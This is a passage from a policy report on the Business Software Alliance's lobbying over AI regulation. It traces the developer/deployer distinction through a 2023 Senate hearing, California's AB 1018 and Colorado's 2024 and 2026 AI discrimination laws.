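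How much protection people need depends on what they are asking for. Espinel's annex includes a Zendesk tool that detects whether a customer wants to make a return or check on a delivery, and sends the request to a suitable employee. A mistake there wastes a few minutes. The annex also includes a system that the charity United Way built with Twilio, a communications software company. The system's AI-assisted phone menu helps direct people who need housing, food, childcare or financial assistance to more than 200 local agencies. A caller sent to the wrong place could spend a night without shelter, although the menu doesn't determine who is eligible for help.

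BSA's reply is therefore weaker here than it is for hiring. Its high-risk list would cover a chatbot that decided who got a flat, but probably not one that gave a homeless caller the wrong number. BSA could fix this by adding systems that people rely on for urgent help to the list, which would keep its approach risk-based. The Maryland chatbot bill had the opposite problem, since it would have treated less serious mistakes, like the Zendesk one, much the same as serious ones.

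### Members that sell to both markets

BSA calls itself the voice of enterprise software, but some of its members have large consumer businesses. The member list in Espinel's September 2023 testimony includes Microsoft but not OpenAI, the maker of the best-known consumer chatbot. BSA's May 2024 Australian submission and its July 2026 letter to senators list both companies. The lists don't give the date OpenAI joined, but it has been a member for at least two years.

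BSA's membership already mixed business and consumer software before OpenAI joined. Espinel's annex promoted Adobe's Creative Cloud as a set of tools for artists, photographers and designers, many of whom work alone. Classing a freelance photographer as a business or a consumer probably affects how Adobe sells the software, but it removes an unwanted object from a picture the same way in either case.

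When a company offers one model in both markets, the rules for using customer data and the control customers have over the model can differ, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users and began offering it to software developers to build into their own products. That same month, OpenAI stopped training its models on data that customers sent through the developer service unless they opted in. It could still train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. A company building on GPT-4 could also write its own standing instructions, for instance to discuss only its products, while OpenAI set up the general-purpose assistant in ChatGPT.

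These differences matter to a business deciding whether to trust the model with confidential documents. They support Salesforce's claim that business customers get different terms on data, at least in this case. But they don't make the underlying model more truthful. Nor do the better data terms show that the user is at work, because a business could use the developer service to build an app for the public.

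BSA can answer that its proposals never depended on sorting its members into enterprise and consumer companies. When OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public, it is both developer and deployer and would have the duties of both. When it supplies a model to a bank, the bank is the deployer. This rule is consistent and better than an exemption for enterprise companies would be. But it also means a legislator can learn who is writing from the phrase "enterprise software" in BSA's letters, but very little about which products a bill should cover.

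### What changes when the buyer is a business

Businesses often buy an AI system for a known purpose, and they can negotiate the contract, switch features off and limit what the system does. All of this can make AI safer and gives lawmakers good reason to treat a narrow tool differently from a chatbot that will discuss anything.

Knowing how a product will be used also makes the seller more responsible. The developer of a general model may not foresee that someone will use it to rank job applicants, but a company that sells a feature for matching applicants to jobs knows that people's livelihoods may depend on the results, and can test for bias before the first sale.

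The business that buys the software holds the contract and controls the settings. Mobley had a Workday username and password, but he had no say in whether an employer turned on the AI and no contract that let him ask how it had scored him. Software can be low-risk because of what it does, such as predicting fonts, but selling it to a business doesn't make it low-risk. In hiring, lending or insurance, the person with the most to lose is usually someone other than the customer.

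## How have lawmakers and critics responded?

Lawmakers have adopted BSA's distinction between developers and deployers far more readily than its description of its members as enterprise companies. Colorado has written the distinction into law twice. The second law, passed in 2026, also says developers can be liable for discrimination, a provision BSA opposed.

### The Senate hearing of September 2023

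No senator disputed the enterprise distinction when Espinel testified in September 2023. Senators mostly asked her about companies' roles and the risks of particular uses, and she found considerable agreement on both.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill to make companies that develop or use AI identify and reduce its risks. She asked whether both kinds of company were responsible for reducing risks before a system is released. Espinel agreed "100 percent" but said their obligations should differ because a bank that uses AI for lending, for example, is the one that knows how it actually made its loans. That example doesn't quite fit the question, because a bank learns how its lending turned out only after it starts using the system. Most of the work before release would therefore fall to the developer.

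When Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked Espinel to explain "the important distinction between a developer and a deployer", he evidently already considered it important. John Hickenlooper, the Colorado Democrat who chaired the hearing, also divided the industry into companies that develop AI and companies that use it. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, suggested that oversight should be specific to a sector or a use, and Espinel preferred to base it on use. In her answers to Young and Luján, she counted decisions about public benefits as high-risk, though they were not on the list in her written testimony.

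Espinel herself brought up business-to-business software in written answers after the hearing. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had asked what part platforms should play in detecting AI-generated content on their sites. She replied that BSA's members, in their business-to-business capacity, "generally do not interact directly with individual consumers (unlike consumer-facing platforms)". She added that many consumer-facing companies might be able to use open standards for tracing where an image came from.

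Espinel drew a more explicit contrast here than in her prepared testimony, effectively passing the question to other companies. The qualification about capacity matters because some BSA members also sell to the public. In the same answers, Espinel supported the chatbot disclosure that BSA later recommended in Australia, and suggested including it in the reply to a person's first question.

She also told Luján that consumer transparency rules may not suit uses that consumers never see, such as supply-chain planning. That is sensible for supply chains, but job applicants don't usually see the software that ranks them either, so whether a product is consumer-facing is a poor guide to whether people need to know about it.

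Ted Cruz of Texas, the full committee's senior Republican, criticized the duties BSA was asking Congress to impose. He compared impact assessments to federal environmental reviews, which he said average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years. He asked for evidence of what mandatory assessments would cost businesses of different sizes, and for a list of the companies Espinel represented that supported such a mandate.

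Espinel answered that a law could limit assessments to a core set of information and companies could reuse processes they were setting up for state privacy laws. She gave no cost figures. In response to the request for a list, she said BSA supported annual assessments and referred Cruz to its membership page. She did not say how many individual members wanted them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, made a similar complaint in a letter to the subcommittee. He said some AI systems change weekly or even daily, and society could not wait months for regulators to sign off on audits or impact assessments. This objection applies less to BSA's proposal, which would let companies do their own assessments without waiting for approval.

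### Colorado's first law

In April 2024, BSA (2024) sent the Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee a largely friendly letter about SB 205, a bill on discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. The bill already had much of what BSA wanted, including a focus on high-risk systems, separate duties for developers and deployers, impact assessments, and enforcement by the attorney general alone. BSA described its members as leaders in "enterprise AI" and reused Cooper's 2021 line about robots and social media, but none of its proposed amendments depended on whether a business or a consumer had bought the software.

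The bill covered decisions affecting "access to, or the availability, cost, or terms of" things such as housing and credit. One amendment BSA wanted would have replaced this phrase with "eligibility for and results in the provision or denial of". Under that wording, a lender whose software approved Black borrowers but charged them more could argue that the law didn't apply, because they got their loans.

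BSA also wanted to delete the duty to report discrimination. Under the bill, a developer that found its system had caused discrimination would have had to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew was using the system. BSA objected that a developer may have no continuing relationship with its customers, and that one customer's discriminatory use does not make other uses discriminatory. BSA is right about a customer that misuses a sound product. But if the product itself is flawed, the other customers need to know, and the Workday case suggests that a single employer may never find the flaw alone.

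The legislature passed the bill that year. In September, BSA's *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a set of slides for a state task force, praised the law's main features. BSA was still unhappy with the reporting duty and worried that the law could cover many companies that do not develop high-risk systems. It asked for clearer definitions of high-risk AI and of the changes that turn a company into a developer. The slides included BSA's "Everyday AI" examples for consumers and businesses.

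### Workday's model bill and the "substantial factor" test

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told the same Senate committee that key parts of Colorado's bill matched Workday's model legislation "almost verbatim". The bill also drew on one in Connecticut. CDT said the working group that helped shape the Connecticut bill had four members from AI companies and their trade groups, but none from unions, civil rights groups or other organisations representing workers and consumers. Meanwhile, BSA was urging Colorado to stay close to the Connecticut bill.

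The bill applied to systems built, marketed or modified to make a consequential decision or to be a "substantial factor" in one. CDT objected mainly to the words "substantial factor", which it argued would let companies opt out. Vendors almost always describe their products as aids to human judgement, and employers always say that a person makes the final decision, even where that person simply approves what the software recommends. A developer could opt out by putting a disclaimer in its marketing, and an employer could do so by having someone rubber-stamp the results.

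The bill would then not require the company to disclose the tool. Applicants who didn't know about the tool could not dispute the claim that it was insubstantial, and regulators might not know about it either. CDT wanted the law to cover any use of AI that could change the outcome of a decision, and it read Connecticut's definition as doing so.

CDT also opposed leaving enforcement to the attorney general and district attorneys. It said the Colorado Civil Rights Division should have authority over discrimination claims involving algorithms, because otherwise the state could have different standards for discrimination by software and by people. BSA praised exclusive enforcement by the attorney general in its letter to the committee that same day.

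CDT criticised the bill and one BSA member's model text, so its loophole argument applies to BSA only if BSA's own wording has the same weakness. BSA asks lawmakers to focus on systems that "determine" eligibility. Read strictly, that is narrower than "substantial factor", since a score that a recruiter can ignore does not determine anything. Espinel seems to have meant something broader, because the bank in her answer to Young used AI "to help make determinations" about loans. BSA could remove most of the doubt by saying that software which ranks or scores people counts even when a person makes the final choice, but its later lobbying has moved in the opposite direction.

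### California's AB 1018

In 2025 BSA opposed California's AB 1018, which covered automated decisions in areas such as housing, jobs, healthcare and credit. The bill would have required developers and deployers to test their systems before use. It would also have given people notice, an explanation, and the right to correct, opt out of or appeal a decision.

Albright called the bill "really misguided" in StateScoop's *Big Tech group calls for California high-risk AI bill to narrow its scope*. He considered phrases such as "tools that are used to assist human decision making" too vague. That phrase describes the kind of software CDT feared would escape Colorado's bill. Albright said that, on a plain reading, the California bill could cover software that a doctor's office uses to schedule appointments, because the software could affect the accessibility of healthcare.

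It's a good example of loose drafting, which a legislature can fix by excluding routine scheduling. Software that predicted which patients were worth seeing first would not be routine scheduling, even if the vendor called it scheduling software.

Albright also said the bill reflected a misunderstanding of how companies build and supply AI. He said every company in the chain would be expected to test for potential high-risk uses, which he called "not feasible". His objection is reasonable for a company whose general-purpose model ends up in thousands of products, but much weaker for one selling a finished hiring tool, which has only a few uses to test for.

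Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who wrote AB 1018, defended it before the Senate Judiciary Committee in July. She said developers build these tools from historical data, and "historical data is full of bias". She was defending the bill in general, but her point also bears on BSA's complaint about how it divides duties between developers and deployers. Such bias enters a system before any customer uses it, which is a reason to give the developer a substantial share of the testing. BSA agreed in its July letter that both developers and deployers "must play a part", but said the bill assigned those parts wrongly.

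### Colorado tries again

Technology companies and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called the requirements of the state's 2024 AI law unworkable, and legislators postponed its effective date to June 2026. A replacement bill failed in a 2025 special session because it proposed joint and several liability for developers and deployers, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Under that rule, someone who wins a case can collect the full sum from either company, whatever its share of the blame.

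In March 2026 a working group appointed by the governor agreed unanimously on a different approach. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that this approach would assign liability to developers and deployers according to the role each played in what went wrong. It became the basis of SB 189, introduced on 1 May.

BSA came out against the bill three days later, saying it would disrupt existing contracts and create an "untested, and unworkable liability scheme". In its letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), BSA welcomed the shorter list of developer disclosures and the end of disclosures to the attorney general, but said the bill confused the roles of developers and deployers.

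BSA's explanation is one of the few places where it uses the enterprise label to support a specific legal argument. BSA repeated its point that developers often can't see how customers make decisions, and added that this was true "particularly in the enterprise context".

BSA wrote on 6 May, and legislators amended the bill that day and again on 8 May, so it was commenting on an earlier draft. The final text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), provides that:

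- a developer or deployer may be liable under existing state anti-discrimination law when AI materially influenced a consequential decision
- courts must divide fault between them according to each one's share
- a developer is liable only if the customer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed, configured or contracted for
- neither company can generally use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination

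Under Colorado's law, the developer of software marketed for scoring job applicants could bear part of the liability if the software scores older people lower and an employer rejects them for that reason. The developer would not be liable if the employer had instead repurposed a tool sold for planning shifts. Colorado's law names developers directly, whereas Mobley had to persuade a federal judge that Workday was acting as the employers' agent.

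These limits address much, but not all, of BSA's complaint that developers would pay for decisions outside their control. The act does not define relative fault, and it is unclear how a court should divide fault when a tool has a discriminatory effect that neither company intended. BSA was also right that the law would disrupt contracts, though that seems to have been the purpose. A large vendor can no longer use its standard terms to shift its share of the liability to a small employer.

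Kim Brown Wilmsen, who chairs the board of the Colorado Technology Association, said the bill "better reflects the difference between developers and deployers" than the 2024 law did, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. BSA and the association both accepted that distinction but disagreed about whether the bill reflected it.

At the bill's first committee hearing, on 5 May, supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado, disability advocates and the state's hospital association. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) shows that Consumer Reports, a communications workers' union and several others asked for amendments. Nobody testified against the bill, and BSA is not among the listed speakers. The Senate passed the final version 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General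 Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

| | What BSA had asked for | What Colorado enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management programmes and impact assessments | Mandatory for high-risk uses | Not required |
| Separate duties for developers and deployers | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement of the new duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |
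| Decisions covered | Eligibility decisions that lead to providing or denying something | Also selection, pay, and prices or terms likely to limit access |
| Developer liability for discrimination | Avoid new liability rules | Yes, for intended uses and in proportion to fault |

The first row is odd because Colorado dropped mandatory assessments, which BSA had supported since 2021. Even BSA's statement against SB 189 called for "robust assessments". The final law gave BSA's members fewer duties to prevent discrimination and more exposure when it happens. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, also regretted the loss of the assessments. Its executive director, Dennis Dougherty, told a House committee that the bill "may be the best we can do right now" but was not a model for other states.

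### Who counts as a consumer in Colorado

SB 189 defines "consumer" to include employees and job applicants. The definition depends on whom the decision affects, not on who bought the software, so a consumer protection law covers an employer's recruiting system, a clear example of enterprise AI.

Legislators also accommodated BSA's argument about low-risk software by exempting specific functions. The law excludes spell-checking, cybersecurity and fraud prevention. It also excludes routine scheduling and customer-service triage, as long as they do not materially influence access to something important. Several of these functions appear in BSA's papers, and the scheduling exclusion addresses the problem Albright had raised in California. Chatbots are exempt if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. This exemption applies equally to public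 chatbots and those sold to other companies.

The law also comes close to what CDT wanted in 2024. AI "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, including by ranking, scoring or recommending. A person's final approval would not by itself exempt a hiring tool. BSA had asked legislators to revise this definition and five others, though its letter did not propose new wording.

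Critics of the final law mostly thought it too weak. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative from Denver, was disappointed that it gave workers and consumers no new right to sue. The law leaves existing rights in place, including the right to sue under anti-discrimination law. A coalition of labour and consumer groups called the law "a good first step" in KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

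Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed "massive amounts of money" for the end of the first, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). He said of the second, "Everybody lost and everybody won," according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

The new duties apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May. The attorney general may write rules clarifying "materially influence" but must first hold a public hearing. Business and technology groups said they would raise their remaining concerns there, and Mabrey promised to return with a stronger bill in 2027.
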